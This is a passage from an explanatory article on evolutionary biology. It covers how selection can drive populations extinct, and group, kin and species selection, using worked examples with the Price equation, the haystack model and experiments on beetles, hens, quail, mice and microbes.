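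Selection can also produce a safeguard. Some *Burkholderia* bacteria release chemical signals that build up as the cells become crowded, and the cells respond by changing their metabolism before they poison themselves. Mutants that lack the signals die much as the *Paenibacillus* do. In nature, a bacterium's neighbours are often close relatives, which also favours restraint.

Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018), in *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution*, describe another experiment, which followed evolution directly. Michael Travisano and colleagues saw population crashes become more frequent as bacteria adapted to a stressful environment. The populations thus became less stable, though more frequent crashes are not the same as extinction.

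### Aggressive males and a selfish chromosome

In animals with two sexes, males often compete in ways that harm females, and the number of females usually limits how many young a population can produce. In 2005, Jean-François Le Galliard and colleagues tested the consequences in outdoor enclosures of common lizards, some with too many males and others with too many females. The surplus males attacked females during mating attempts, and the females survived less well and had fewer young. A surplus of males therefore tended to grow, whereas it would have shrunk if the males had mostly harmed each other. The researchers projected a high risk of extinction for populations with too many males.

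The experiment shows how a trait that helps males compete can harm their population, but the researchers chose the sex ratios and nothing evolved during the experiment. The extinctions occurred only in the projections. Females can also evolve resistance to harassment, and Parvinen and Dieckmann cite a model in which this resistance prevents the collapse.

One selfish trait that does spread is carried on a sex chromosome. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* have an X chromosome that destroys the sperm carrying a Y. Nearly all their young are daughters, and every daughter inherits that X. If these males have 100 young, as many as other males, the X reaches nearly all of them, while an ordinary X from the father would reach about 50.

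The selection for an even sex ratio that Fisher described doesn't stop the selfish X from spreading. When males are rare, sons have many young, which benefits any gene that sons can inherit. But a father never passes his X to his sons, so their success doesn't help a gene on his X. If all broods are the same size, only 5% of the next generation are male when 90% of fathers carry the selfish X, and only 0.5% when 99% do.

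In a 2010 study, Tom Price, Greg Hurst and Nina Wedell followed laboratory populations that contained this chromosome. When they allowed each female only one mate, the selfish X spread and several populations died out for lack of males. The chromosome did less well when females mated with more than one male, and those populations were protected. A male that destroys half of his sperm has less to compete with when another male's sperm is present, so multiple mating reduces his own reproductive success.

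In 2018, Andrea Crisanti's group at Imperial College London provided a stronger demonstration in mosquitoes. They engineered a gene that copied itself into both members of a chromosome pair and made females with two copies sterile. In two caged populations, the gene rose from an eighth of the chromosomes to all of them within 7 to 11 generations, and both populations collapsed. The researchers designed the gene to do this, but once released into the cages, it spread only because it left more copies than the ordinary version, even as egg production fell.

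In both insects, the selfish unit is a piece of DNA that gains at the expense of the insect's other genes. These cases are clear proof that selection can drive a population extinct, but they are less direct evidence about animals that overuse their food. The closest experimental parallel to such overuse is *Myxococcus*, in which the shared resource is the cells' joint effort to make spores.

### Why proof in the wild is hard

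In a laboratory, researchers can test whether cheaters drove a population extinct by keeping frozen ancestors and running a control without the cheaters, but nobody can restart an extinct wild population with its earlier trait to see whether it would have survived. The decline of a wild population also usually removes the individuals biologists would need to study, and fossils seldom show whether a change was inherited or what advantage it gave. Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that evolutionary suicide may be fairly common, given how many species have died out, but they accept that researchers can't distinguish it from other causes of extinction in the fossil record.

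To establish that selection drove a particular population extinct, biologists would have to show that the population could sustain itself before the trait changed, that the change was genetic, and that individuals with the new trait left more offspring than their neighbours while numbers fell. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as a shift in climate, hunting or habitat clearance by people, or the arrival of a new disease or predator. A rival species may have pushed out a population that its own evolution had only weakened. Very small populations also die out through inbreeding and chance, whatever made them small.

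The evolution of other species is particularly hard to rule out as a cause of extinction. Nguyen and Vural (2021), in *Extinction in complex communities as driven by adaptive dynamics*, simulated communities of 100 species that kept adapting to one another, and tried to predict which would die out first. Extending each species' early decline in a straight line gave the right answer only 54% of the time. Accounting for indirect effects raised this to 93%. So in nearly half of the cases, changes elsewhere in the community caused the extinction of a species that had not seemed to be in the most danger. A biologist who studied only the species that died out could easily attribute its extinction to the wrong trait.

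The Irish elk, an extinct giant deer, shows how these difficulties combine. Its antlers could span about three and a half metres, and selection could have produced them if males with larger antlers won more mates. A popular explanation for the extinction is that the antlers eventually became too great a burden. But the species lived for hundreds of thousands of years, and its last known members died in Siberia less than 8,000 years ago, after the climate and vegetation had changed and while people were hunting large animals across the region. The antlers may have contributed to the extinction by making it harder for males to find enough food as the plants changed.

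## Selection between groups within a species

When a population dies out because it has overeaten its food supply, members of the same species may move in from elsewhere. If the newcomers come from populations that used their food more sparingly, the species as a whole becomes more restrained, even though selfish animals did better than restrained ones within every population. Biologists call this group selection, meaning change caused by some groups within a species surviving or reproducing better than others. The groups may be herds, colonies or human societies, though the human case is complicated because people also inherit customs.

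### Two groups of a hundred

In a simple example, one group of 100 animals has 80 restrained members and another group of 100 has 20. The rest are selfish. A restrained animal's fitness is 2 minus the fraction of its group that is selfish, and a selfish animal's fitness is 0.1 higher than a restrained animal's in the same group.

| Group | Restrained before | Restrained fitness | Selfish fitness | Animals after | Restrained after |
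|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 182 | 79.1% |
| B | 20% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 128 | 18.8% |
| Both | 50% | | | 310 | 54.2% |

The proportion of restrained animals falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole, because most of them live in group A, which grows faster.

George Price, an American working in London, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two effects. *The Price Equation Program* gives it in this form for groups:

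change in average *p* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w*Δ*p*)

Here *p* is the share of a group's members that are restrained, Δ*p* is the change in that share within the group, and *w* is the group's average fitness divided by the average for the whole population. The first term, a covariance, measures how much more the groups with a higher *p* reproduce than the others. The second is the average change in *p* within groups, giving more weight to groups that grow faster.

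Average fitness is 1.82 in group A, 1.28 in group B and 1.55 overall, so *w* is 1.174 for A and 0.826 for B. The two terms are then

between groups: [0.174 × 0.3 + (−0.174) × (−0.3)]/2 = +0.052

within groups: [1.174 × (−0.0088) + 0.826 × (−0.0125)]/2 = −0.010

They add up to +0.042, which is the rise from 50% to 54.2%.

The first term is nonzero only because the groups differ. If all 310 animals mix and form two new groups with 54.2% restrained members in each, the covariance is zero, and restraint drops to 52.6% in the next generation. If the original groups had first swapped only a quarter of their members, they would have started at 65% and 35% restrained, and restraint would have declined slightly. Groups of 100 that form at random differ even less. Their restrained share is typically within about 5 percentage points of the average, whereas restraint breaks even in this example at about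 16 points.

Restraint doesn't last if the groups stay apart forever, either. If both keep growing under the same rules, the restrained share of all the animals peaks at about 69% in the eighth generation, when nearly all of them belong to group A. After that, only the decline inside group A matters, and the share is back below half by the 24th generation. For restraint to last, something must keep renewing the differences between groups, for instance a few animals from successful groups founding new ones.

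### Harm that leaks out or arrives late

In the example, each group suffers all the damage its own members do, without delay. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Restrained share after one generation |
|---|---|
| Damage stays in the group and is immediate | 54.2% |
| Damage spreads evenly over both groups | 48.4% |
| Damage appears only after the groups have mixed | 48.8% |
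| Each group fills exactly 100 places | 48.9% |

When the damage spreads evenly, the population still grows to 310, so the total harm is the same. But group A now bears half of the harm that group B causes, and restraint declines. In the third case, both groups grow almost equally fast while they are separate, and by the time the damage appears, their descendants live side by side and suffer alike. In the last case, group A's better condition gives it no extra places, as in the earlier example where each group of four filled four places with its own young.

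Restraint can become more common even if only part of the damage stays in the group that causes it. In this example, if the rest spreads evenly over both groups, restraint becomes more common as long as more than 28% stays. If the groups differed less, a larger share would have to stay.

### Wynne-Edwards and the haystacks

Wynne-Edwards thought that restrained groups outlast those that exhaust their food. He suggested that mass gatherings, such as the evening flights of starlings, let a population gauge its density and breed less when it was crowded.

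The ornithologist David Lack replied that restraint in breeding can benefit the individual. A bird that lays eight eggs but can feed only three chicks leaves fewer young than one that lays five and raises four. According to West and colleagues, field studies supported him by showing that animals were breeding at the rate that gave them the most offspring over a lifetime, which left no restraint for group selection to explain.

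The British biologist John Maynard Smith objected on theoretical grounds. He recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he, Lack and two colleagues had discussed the idea one evening in Oxford and agreed that it was interesting but false. They wanted to distinguish it from Hamilton's work on relatives, which they thought was right, and the term "kin selection" came out of that discussion.

Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, asked how far group selection could account for behaviour that limits a population's density. He based his answer on an imaginary species of mouse that lives only in haystacks (described by David Sloan Wilson in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*). One fertilised female settles in each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population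 and colonise new haystacks. Some mice carry a gene for aggression and others a gene for docility. Haystacks of docile mice produce more mice, but if even one of the founding pair's four genes is for aggression, copies of it replace all the genes for docility in that haystack before the mice leave.

The consequences follow from a little algebra. Every haystack ends up entirely docile or entirely aggressive, so a new one starts out docile only if both parents came from docile haystacks. If *p* is the docile share of the mice that leave, the probability of this is *p*². Suppose that a docile haystack produces *k* times as many mice as an aggressive one. The docile share then rises only if

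*k* > 1 + 1/*p*

For docility to spread when half of the mice are docile, haystacks of docile mice must be more than three times as productive as the others. They must be more than 11 times as productive when a tenth of the mice are docile, and more than 101 times when one in a hundred is. A new mutation for docility starts out rare, so it has almost no chance of spreading.

Wilson considers it a fatally biased assumption that selection within a haystack eliminates the docile, altruistic gene completely. In ProSocial World's next instalment, he writes that it needn't, and gives the example of a haystack founded with one altruistic gene in four. After ten generations the altruistic share might have fallen to 8% rather than zero, while the haystack might be 40% more productive than a wholly selfish one. When Wilson reworked the model in the 1980s with this kind of gradual decline, altruism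 could spread even from a low starting point.

His objection is right, but altruism loses with the figures he uses to illustrate it. If a wholly selfish haystack sends out 100 genes, the mixed one sends out 140, of which 8%, or about 11, are altruistic. It would have to send out 25 altruistic genes for altruism to keep its share of the population. The outcome depends on how fast selfishness spreads inside a group compared with how much it slows the group's growth, and the haystack model had assumed the fastest possible spread.

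### Isolation and the death of groups

Maynard Smith also listed the conditions that group selection would need, quoted in *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards [updated]* (2012), a post on a blog about the history of ecology. Groups must be isolated from one another for a time, since restraint disappears from mixed groups. One or a few founders must start each group, or groups made up only of restrained individuals would never arise. A group that outgrows its food supply must not immediately start taking its restrained neighbours' food.

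That last requirement is the biggest problem for the idea that evolution protects shared environments. If a herd that has overgrazed its own valley can walk into the next one, where a more restrained herd has left plenty of grass, it avoids starving and the restrained herd bears the consequences.

The biologist Gregory Pollock complained in 1989 that critics had attacked a position Wynne-Edwards never held. Wynne-Edwards had written about populations spread continuously over the land, whose members stay close to where they were born, not about sealed groups. According to the blog post, however, Maynard Smith argued that the process would fail without sealed groups, because nothing else in Wynne-Edwards's account stopped cheats from spreading. He didn't claim that Wynne-Edwards had proposed such groups.

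In 1976, Maynard Smith specified more exactly how isolated the groups must be. West and colleagues report that he found this kind of group selection fails if each group sends out more than one migrant that goes on to breed elsewhere. When a selfish migrant joins a restrained group, its descendants gradually replace the other members. If each selfish group converts more than one other group in this way before it dies out, selfishness spreads faster than extinction can remove it.

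Slow damage makes this condition much harder to meet. If selfish animals ruin their group's pasture in ten generations, the group must send out fewer than one successful migrant in that time. If the ruin takes a thousand generations, even one successful migrant every 500 generations is too many.

Crespi, in *Selection*, raises the further difficulty that two conditions favouring group selection tend to conflict. Group selection works best when groups differ greatly and also die out and re-form often, before selfishness has taken over inside them. But when groups form and dissolve often, their members tend to mix, which makes the groups alike.

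### Group selection and kin selection

The theory of group selection returned in the 1970s in a different form. Wilson and others modelled groups that exist for only part of a life cycle, such as insects that share a leaf until they are grown and then fly off to mate with the whole population. Selection can act between these groups if they contribute different numbers of young to the next generation, as the two groups of 100 do if their members mix afterwards, even if no group dies out.

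In 1975, Hamilton reworked his own theory with Price's equation, and it became clear that these models and kin selection overlap. The two groups of 100 can illustrate this. Each selfish animal gains 0.1 and lowers the fitness of all 100 group members by 0.01, so it does 1 of damage in total. An animal's relatedness to its whole group, itself included, equals the variance in restraint between the groups divided by the total variance:

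0.09/0.25 = 0.36

Restraint spreads here under Hamilton's rule, because 0.36 × 1 is greater than the private gain of 0.1. The break-even relatedness is 0.1, which corresponds to groups about 16 points either side of the average, as in the calculation with groups. "Relatedness" in this broad sense requires only that group members resemble one another genetically, though common ancestry is by far the most common reason they do.

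Many biologists conclude that the two descriptions refer to the same process. *Price's equation made clear* calls the decades of fierce debate "largely over nothing". The remaining disagreement, which can still be heated, is about which description is more useful.

West and colleagues prefer inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness, as part of its own success. They argue that such models are easier to build and to connect with data, since biologists can measure relatedness from genes. The approach distinguishes helping that repays the helper from helping that benefits only its kin, and biologists have used it to predict conflicts within families and insect colonies in detail. West and colleagues know of no case that the new group selection models can explain and inclusive fitness cannot. They worry that readers will take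 the success of the new models as support for Wynne-Edwards and go back to believing that animals act for the good of the species.

The other camp uses the term multilevel selection because selection can act on genes, individuals and groups at the same time. According to Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection*, Wilson and the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson, who are not related, treat kin selection as a special case of group selection, in which kinship matters because it makes groups differ. They summarise their position as "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." Looking at both levels shows a conflict that a single total can hide. In the example, the net change was +4.2 points despite a steady loss inside both groups, and that loss would take over as soon as the groups became alike.

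One example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which quickly uses up the oxygen in a still liquid except near the surface. Some mutants secrete a polymer that holds cells together in a floating mat. Other cells in the mat get the oxygen without making the polymer, and if they become too numerous the mat sinks and all of them die. Mats with enough polymer-makers survive and divide. The cells in a mat are mostly close relatives, so this can be correctly described as either group selection or kin selection.

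Price's equation can attribute change to selection between groups even when no animal affects any other. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* formally defines group selection as the covariance between groups. Suppose that the selfish animals in the example harmed nobody and simply had a fitness of 2.1 instead of 2. Group B would grow slightly faster because it contained more of the fitter type, and by this definition selection between groups would account for 36% of the decline in restraint. *Beyond formal equivalence* therefore argues that the algebra has to be interpreted in light of the process that produced the numbers.

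A minority rejects the equivalence between group selection and inclusive fitness. In 2010, E. O. Wilson and the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita argued in *Nature* that inclusive fitness works only under restrictive assumptions, and more than 130 biologists signed a reply saying that the three had misunderstood the theory. Under either theory, selection does not favour restraint in a well-mixed population, because it has neither the differences between groups that group selection requires nor the relatedness that inclusive fitness requires.

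### Beetles, hens and quail

Michael Wade carried out the classic experiment in 1976 with flour beetles, which eat one another's eggs and young. Every 37 days, he counted the adults in each colony and founded the next set of colonies from the largest ones in one line and the smallest in another. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, colonies averaged 178 adults in the first line and only 20 in the second. The beetles had evolved differences in cannibalism, among other traits, and the lines responded to Wade's choices even when selection among individuals worked in the opposite direction.

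This response was stronger than theorists had expected. According to lecture notes from the University of Utah, the discrepancy arose because early models tacitly assumed that each gene's effect was independent of other genes and other individuals. If a beetle's success depends on which other beetles share its flour, small differences between founders can produce large differences between colonies.

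*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that a farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs may end up with fewer eggs, because in a shared cage those hens are often the ones that peck and cannibalise the others. If one of these hens lays 40 more eggs than average but causes each of her eight cage-mates to lay 20 fewer, the cage produces 120 fewer eggs overall.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, selected whole cages of hens for breeding instead. Each cage held the daughters of one cockerel, and the breeder kept or rejected the family as a unit.

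| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, hens in shared cages survived about as well as unselected hens that lived alone, 9.1% of which died. Most of the improvement had come by the third generation. In comparable work that began with the same stock, selection on individual hens reduced survival.

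Since the hens in each cage were sisters or half-sisters, the experiment supports kin selection as much as group selection. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) later tested how much the family grouping contributed, in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. They housed quail in cages of 16 and bred from those with the best estimated genes for weight at 43 days. Cage-mates were relatives in one line and came from different families in the other. They ranked the birds in both lines by the same method, which used the records of a bird's relatives as well as its own.

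The quail's weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages. In the mixed cages it rose by 0.13 grams, too little to distinguish from no change. In the later rounds, 6.6% of birds died in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. A quail that grows by driving others from the trough improves its own record in both kinds of cage, but in a family cage it also harms the records of its relatives, which makes its genes less likely to be selected.

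*Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reviewed work on plants, insects and birds and found group selection in every study, often as strong as individual selection. When experimenters selected individual plants for large leaves, the next generation had smaller leaves, presumably because the selected plants had grown large leaves by suppressing their neighbours.

These experiments show that selection between groups can work against selfish harm, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does so in nature. Muir and colleagues suggest that suitable conditions may be common, because in their calculations selection in family groups achieves nearly the best possible result when the group's performance gets only 20% of the weight. But in all of these experiments, people confined the animals, stopped the losing groups from spreading and judged the groups while they were still together.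 In the wild, no breeder removes an overgrazing herd before its young disperse, and the damage may not appear until long after they have left.

### A selfish gene in wild mice

Biologists have looked for natural group selection in house mice that carry the t-haplotype, a block of genes on one chromosome. A male with one copy passes it to as many as 95% of his young, instead of the usual half, by disabling the sperm that lack it. Females pass it on normally. Many versions kill young with two copies before birth, and others make males with two copies sterile.

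Suppose that a male transmits the lethal version to a fraction *m* of his young. In one large, well-mixed population, selection for the biased transmission and selection against dying embryos balance when the share of adults that carry the haplotype is

1 − √(1/*m* − 1)

When *m* is 0.95, this comes to 77%. Surveys of wild mice usually find it in far fewer, often in a quarter or less.

In the early 1960s, Lewontin proposed that selection between groups accounts for much of the gap. House mice often live in small family groups. In a group of a few adults, the sterile version can by chance replace the normal chromosome completely, and the group then dies out for lack of fertile males. Groups with few or no copies survive. This is a favourable case for group selection because the harm falls on the group that carries the gene and destroys that group within a few generations.

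The mouse example is uncertain, however, and Crespi describes it only as a possible one. Mice move between groups more than the early simulations assumed, and there are rival explanations. For example, males with the haplotype have fewer working sperm, so they do badly when a female mates with several males, as do fruit flies with the selfish X chromosome.

Migration may also protect the gene from the effects of the damage it does to groups. In 2018, Jan-Niklas Runge and Anna Lindholm reported that among mice in a Swiss barn, young carriers of the t-haplotype were more likely to emigrate than other young mice. If carriers leave before their group fails and breed elsewhere, selection between groups acts much less strongly against the gene. Early departure could protect a tendency to overuse food in the same way.

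### Predators that exhaust their own neighbourhood

Animals often live in a continuous population without clear group boundaries, as Wynne-Edwards's defenders stressed. Selection can favour restraint there too if the young settle near their parents and the prey recovers only locally, because lineages that overeat run out of food around them. Theorists call the result prudent predation, though the predators have no foresight.

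*Clonal selection prevents tragedy of the commons when neighbors compete* (Juul, Sneppen and Mathiesen, 2018) describes a simulation of three species on a square grid. Species 1 overgrows species 2, species 2 overgrows species 3, and species 3 overgrows species 1, as in rock, paper, scissors. An individual can take over only a neighbouring square, and its offspring there inherits its growth rate, sometimes raised or lowered by 2%.

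When only species 1 can evolve, its growth rate rises at first, because a faster mutant reaches the next square of prey before its slower neighbours. But fast mutants soon form their own patches, consume all the prey within reach, and end up surrounded by species 3, which wipes them out. Slower lineages take longer to finish a cluster of prey, and by then the cluster has often grown into contact with another one.

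Juul and colleagues derived the speed at which a cluster of prey runs out just as it joins the next one. If *x* is how many times faster species 1 grows than the other two,

*x* = 1 + 2/√*x*

which gives *x* ≈ 2.3. In the simulations, the rate settled at about 2.4. Species 1 is therefore still a good deal greedier than its rivals, but selection stops it before its food supply collapses.

The restraint disappears if the prey and predators mix freely, as they did in Dawkins's lion example. It also depends on which species can evolve. If all three evolve, each keeps speeding up, but they stay in balance. If only species 1 and 2 evolve, both keep speeding up until they die out and only species 3 remains, so selection can drive species extinct even when they live in one place.

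Selection between groups has some experimental support from microbes. In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues let a virus and the bacteria it infects evolve in plates of small wells, with a robot moving samples between wells. When the virus could reach only neighbouring wells, selection favoured types that used up their bacteria more slowly. When it could reach any well, faster types took over, because they could find fresh hosts before they ran out of bacteria in their own well.

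The advantage of restraint also depends on how quickly a greedy lineage exhausts its patches. Suppose that a greedy lineage founds 0.15 new patches per generation from each patch it occupies, while a restrained one founds 0.1 and its patches last for 20 generations. Each restrained patch then gives rise to 2 others. If the greedy lineage exhausts a patch in 5 generations, each of its patches gives rise to only 0.75 others, and the lineage dies out. But if it takes 50 generations to exhaust a patch, each gives rise to 7.5 others, and the greedy lineage spreads faster than the restrained one even though it exhausts the patches it occupies.

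## Selection between species

Selection between groups cannot favour restraint once selfish behaviour has spread through every group of a species, because no restrained neighbours are left to move in when one group ruins its food supply. Another species might move in instead. If selfish species die out more often than restrained ones, or split into new species less often, restraint can become more common among species even though selfish individuals do better within each of them. Biologists call this species selection, meaning change caused by heritable differences in how often species die out or split.

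Suppose that 50 species of grazing animal are restrained and 50 are greedy. Both kinds split into new species at a rate of 0.3 per million years, but restrained species go extinct at a rate of 0.2 and greedy ones at 0.4. After ten million years there are about 136 restrained species and 18 greedy ones, so the restrained share rises from 50% to 88%. The calculation counts species rather than animals, so a greedy species with a billion members counts the same as a restrained one with ten thousand.

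Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, applies Lewontin's three principles to species. Species must differ in some trait, the trait must affect how long they last or how often they split into new species, and related species must resemble each other in that trait more than they would by chance. The size of a species' geographic range meets all three conditions. Widespread species tend to last longer, and closely related species tend to have ranges of similar size. Selfish behaviour could meet the conditions too, since the animals that start a new species come from the old one and bring its habits with them.

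### Traits of species and traits of their members

The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba argued in the 1980s that true species selection requires a trait that belongs to the species as a whole. Geographic range is such a trait, because no single animal has a range in this sense, but diet is a trait of individuals. Vrba pointed out that wildebeest and their relatives, which are specialised grazers, have split into many more species than the lineage of the impala, which eats a wider variety of plants. She regarded this as a side effect of how individual antelopes feed, and called the idea the effect hypothesis. By her standard, if a species dies out because its members eat too much, that is not species selection either.

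In 1993, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued instead that species selection requires only that a trait affect whether species survive or split, even if the trait merely sums up the traits of individuals. Their main example was variability, which summarises how the members of a species differ. A species whose members differ a good deal is more likely to include some that can withstand a new disease.

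Jablonski accepts both processes and gives them separate names. He uses "species sorting", or species selection in the broad sense, for any difference in speciation or extinction that results from the organisms' own biology. Strict species selection is the part that depends on species-level traits. To identify such a trait, he asks whether it has the same consequences however it arises. For example, a wide geographic range counts as a species-level trait if it protects a species equally well whether it results from larvae that drift far or adults that tolerate cold.

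For shared environments, the choice between the two definitions is mostly a matter of terminology. If species whose members overuse their environment die out sooner, the proportion of restrained species rises by the same amount under either definition. The definitions differ over whether restraint in the surviving species counts as an adaptation for the survival of species. On Vrba's view it doesn't, because selection acted on individuals, and the survival or extinction of the species was only a consequence.

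### How often restraint breaks down

The example with 100 species assumed that restrained species stay restrained. In reality, a selfish mutation can arise in one of them and spread. Let *d* be the advantage of restrained species, meaning how much faster their numbers grow than those of greedy species, and let *q* be the rate at which restrained species turn greedy. If greedy species never turn back, the restrained share *p* changes as follows:

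d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)*d* − *qp*

It settles at

1 − *q*/*d*

or at zero if *q* is greater than *d*. In the example, *d* is 0.2 per million years.

| A restrained species turns greedy on average once in | Restrained share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | 95% |
| 20 million years | 75% |
| 10 million years | 50% |
| 5 million years or less | 0% |

Restraint can break down far more often than that. Take a species with 100,000 births per generation, in which one newborn in ten million carries a new mutation that makes it greedier and gives it a 5% advantage. This mutation arises once in 100 generations. Most new mutations, even useful ones, disappear by accident while they are rare, and one with a 5% advantage has about a 10% chance of becoming established. So one becomes established about every 1,000 generations, or every 5,000 years if a generation lasts five years. That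 is a thousand times too often for species selection to preserve any restraint.

Species selection can therefore maintain restraint only where selfish behaviour rarely evolves, for instance because few mutations can produce it or because it usually harms the individual too.

### A rival that doesn't fight

In 1939, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that "it does not pay a species to be too well adapted". He thought a species that became too efficient might destroy its food and starve, and suggested that this could explain much of the diversity in nature. The historian of science Helena Cronin later dismissed the remark as a concession to his socialism.

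Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues (2007) defend Haldane in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*. They argue that selfishness can lead to a species' extinction even without evolutionary suicide. It may weaken the species just enough for another to drive it extinct by using the same resources better, which ecologists call competitive exclusion.

In their model, selfishness *z* is how much individuals invest in fighting each other, for example over breeding sites, and runs from 0 to 1. A mutant that invests *z*′ has a fitness of

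(*z*′/*z*)<sup>*a*</sup>(1 − *cz*′) × *R*

Here *a* is the incentive to fight, *c* sets how much fighting harms the fighter, and *R* is the average number of offspring that the population's resources allow. When *a* is 0.1, an animal that fights 10% harder than the others gains only about 1% from it. Rankin and colleagues treat the incentive as a property of the species. For instance, animals whose food lies in dense, defensible patches have more to gain from fighting than animals whose food is scattered.

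Fighting reduces *R*, but the whole population shares that harm, so it cancels out as before. Selection stops increasing selfishness only when the extra gain equals the extra harm to the fighter, which happens at

*z* = *a*/[*c*(1 + *a*)]

With *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, this is 0.1/1.1, or 0.0909.

Suppose fighting wastes a fraction *z* of the resources. A species living alone is then 9% less dense than it would be without fighting, a loss it can easily survive. Then a second species arrives whose members never fight. The two species use the same range of resources, such as seeds of different sizes, but the fighters are better at using small seeds and the peaceful species is better at using large ones.

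The densities in the table come from the model's equations. The calculation assumes that the two species' diets overlap so much that an animal of the fighting species would leave 1.08 surviving young if it didn't fight and the habitat was already full of the peaceful species.

| Incentive to fight | Selfishness | Fighters living alone | Fighters with a peaceful rival | The peaceful rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
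| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 95 | 18 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 91 | 0 | 100 |

Fighting that reduces a species by 5% when it has no competitor reduces it by almost two-thirds when it has one. In the last row, an animal that wastes 9.1% of its resources would leave only 1.08 × 0.909, or 0.98, young where the rival is established, so its species cannot persist. Rankin and colleagues likewise find that the two species coexist when the incentive is 0.05 and that the fighters die out when it is 0.1, before their selfishness reaches 0.0909.

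The rival's arrival doesn't reduce the benefit an individual gets from fighting, so the fighting species doesn't become more peaceful as it declines. Any increase in restraint comes from another species replacing it.

Rankin and colleagues compare their result with work on rotifers, microscopic animals that can reproduce with or without sex. Investing more in sex didn't change a species' density when it lived alone, but it made the species more likely to be driven out by competitors when other species were present. The comparison shows how a trait that is harmless to a species in isolation can harm it under competition, although sex isn't selfish in the relevant sense.

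### Communities of many species

Rankin and colleagues also simulated whole communities. They gave each species a random incentive to fight and let selfishness evolve from a low starting level. A species died out when its density fell below a threshold. In one set of runs, each species lived alone. In the other, species competed and could also split into daughter species, each with a slightly different diet and incentive from its parent. Each set continued until 500 runs had ended with at least one surviving species.

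| Median incentive to fight | Very wasteful fighting | Less wasteful fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting species | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| Survivors living alone | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| Survivors in communities | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The median roughly halved among isolated species and at least roughly halved again in communities. The pattern also held when Rankin and colleagues changed the length of the runs, the starting incentives and the size of new species. In most runs, they gave animals less reason to fight when their population was sparse, which made extinction less likely.

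Two features of the simulation make species selection look stronger than it may be in nature. First, selfishness evolves within each species, but the incentive changes only when a species splits (*q* is zero in the earlier formula). In a real population, a mutation that let an animal gain more from fighting would spread, but the simulation doesn't allow for this. Second, new species form often, because each species has a 5% chance of splitting at every time step and a run lasts 3,000 steps. This gives species selection many chances to act. The isolated species never split, so the difference between the two sets of runs reflects the extra new species as well as competition.

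Rankin and colleagues also offer a rival to their own explanation. Disastrously selfish species may be rare because the incentives to fight were never strong enough to cause many extinctions, leaving little for species selection to remove. Both explanations predict that living species will be restrained enough to survive, so their survival doesn't show which is right. The researchers suggest studying species that people have introduced to new places. If the species-selection explanation is right, species with intense internal conflict should fail more often against unfamiliar competitors, and extreme conflict should be rarer where many species live together.

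### When the greedy species wins

In the model, fighting harms only the species that fights. The peaceful species doesn't gain the resources that the fighters waste. In nature it might, which would make the fighters' exclusion even more likely. Overuse of a food that both species eat differs because it also harms the competitor.

Suppose a careful species can maintain its numbers only while the shared food is above 40% of its full level, and a greedy species, which harvests harder, needs only 20%. Once the greedy species has eaten the food down to 30%, it is still growing while the careful species is dying out, a process called competitive exclusion. If the food cannot recover once it falls below 25%, the greedy species then destroys it and goes extinct too, but the careful species has already died out and cannot benefit.

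Competition between species works against waste that weakens only the wasteful species, but it can favour a species that strips a resource its competitors also need. A species that uses its resources sparingly is safer if it eats something else or lives where the wasteful species can't reach.

### Females that need no males

The most widely accepted case of species selection concerns the loss of sex. A female that reproduces without males can have only daughters, all of which produce young themselves, while half of a sexual female's young are sons. If the two types have the same number of young and are otherwise equal, the asexual type doubles relative to the sexual one every generation. After about 20 generations, a single asexual female among a million sexual ones would have as many descendants as all the others combined.

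Only about one animal species in a thousand is thought to reproduce entirely without sex. Most of these, such as some whiptail lizards, have close sexual relatives, which suggests that their lineages are young. The usual explanation is that asexual lineages appear now and then, do well for a time, and then die out because they accumulate harmful mutations or adapt too slowly to new conditions. The harm is delayed, and selection within the species doesn't prevent it.

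Doug Jones, commenting on Turchin's blog post *For the Good of the Species* (2018), writes that even Williams and Maynard Smith were prepared to accept selection between species in this case, because sexual species seldom give rise to asexual ones. Extinction can therefore remove asexual species as fast as they arise, which is the condition that *q* be smaller than *d*. In mammals the change to asexual reproduction may be close to impossible, because some genes work only when they come from the father and others only when they come from the mother. An embryo without a father lacks working copies of the genes that must come from the father.

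But species selection can't be the whole reason for sex. Williams himself pointed out in the 1970s that many organisms, such as aphids, reproduce both sexually and asexually within a year. If sex brought no advantage within a few generations, individuals that reproduced only asexually should have taken over such species long ago. One possible short-term advantage is that sexually produced offspring differ from one another, which makes it harder for parasites to adapt to all of them.

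The youth of asexual lineages is also weaker evidence than it looks. Karel Janko and colleagues showed in 2008 that if new clones keep arising and only a limited number can persist at a time, most living clones will be young even if age does them no harm, because older ones will have been replaced by chance. Bdelloid rotifers, tiny animals that seemed to have lived without sex for tens of millions of years, were for decades the standard exception to the rule that asexual lineages are young. Recent genetic work suggests that some of them do exchange genes.

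### Nightshades that reject their own pollen

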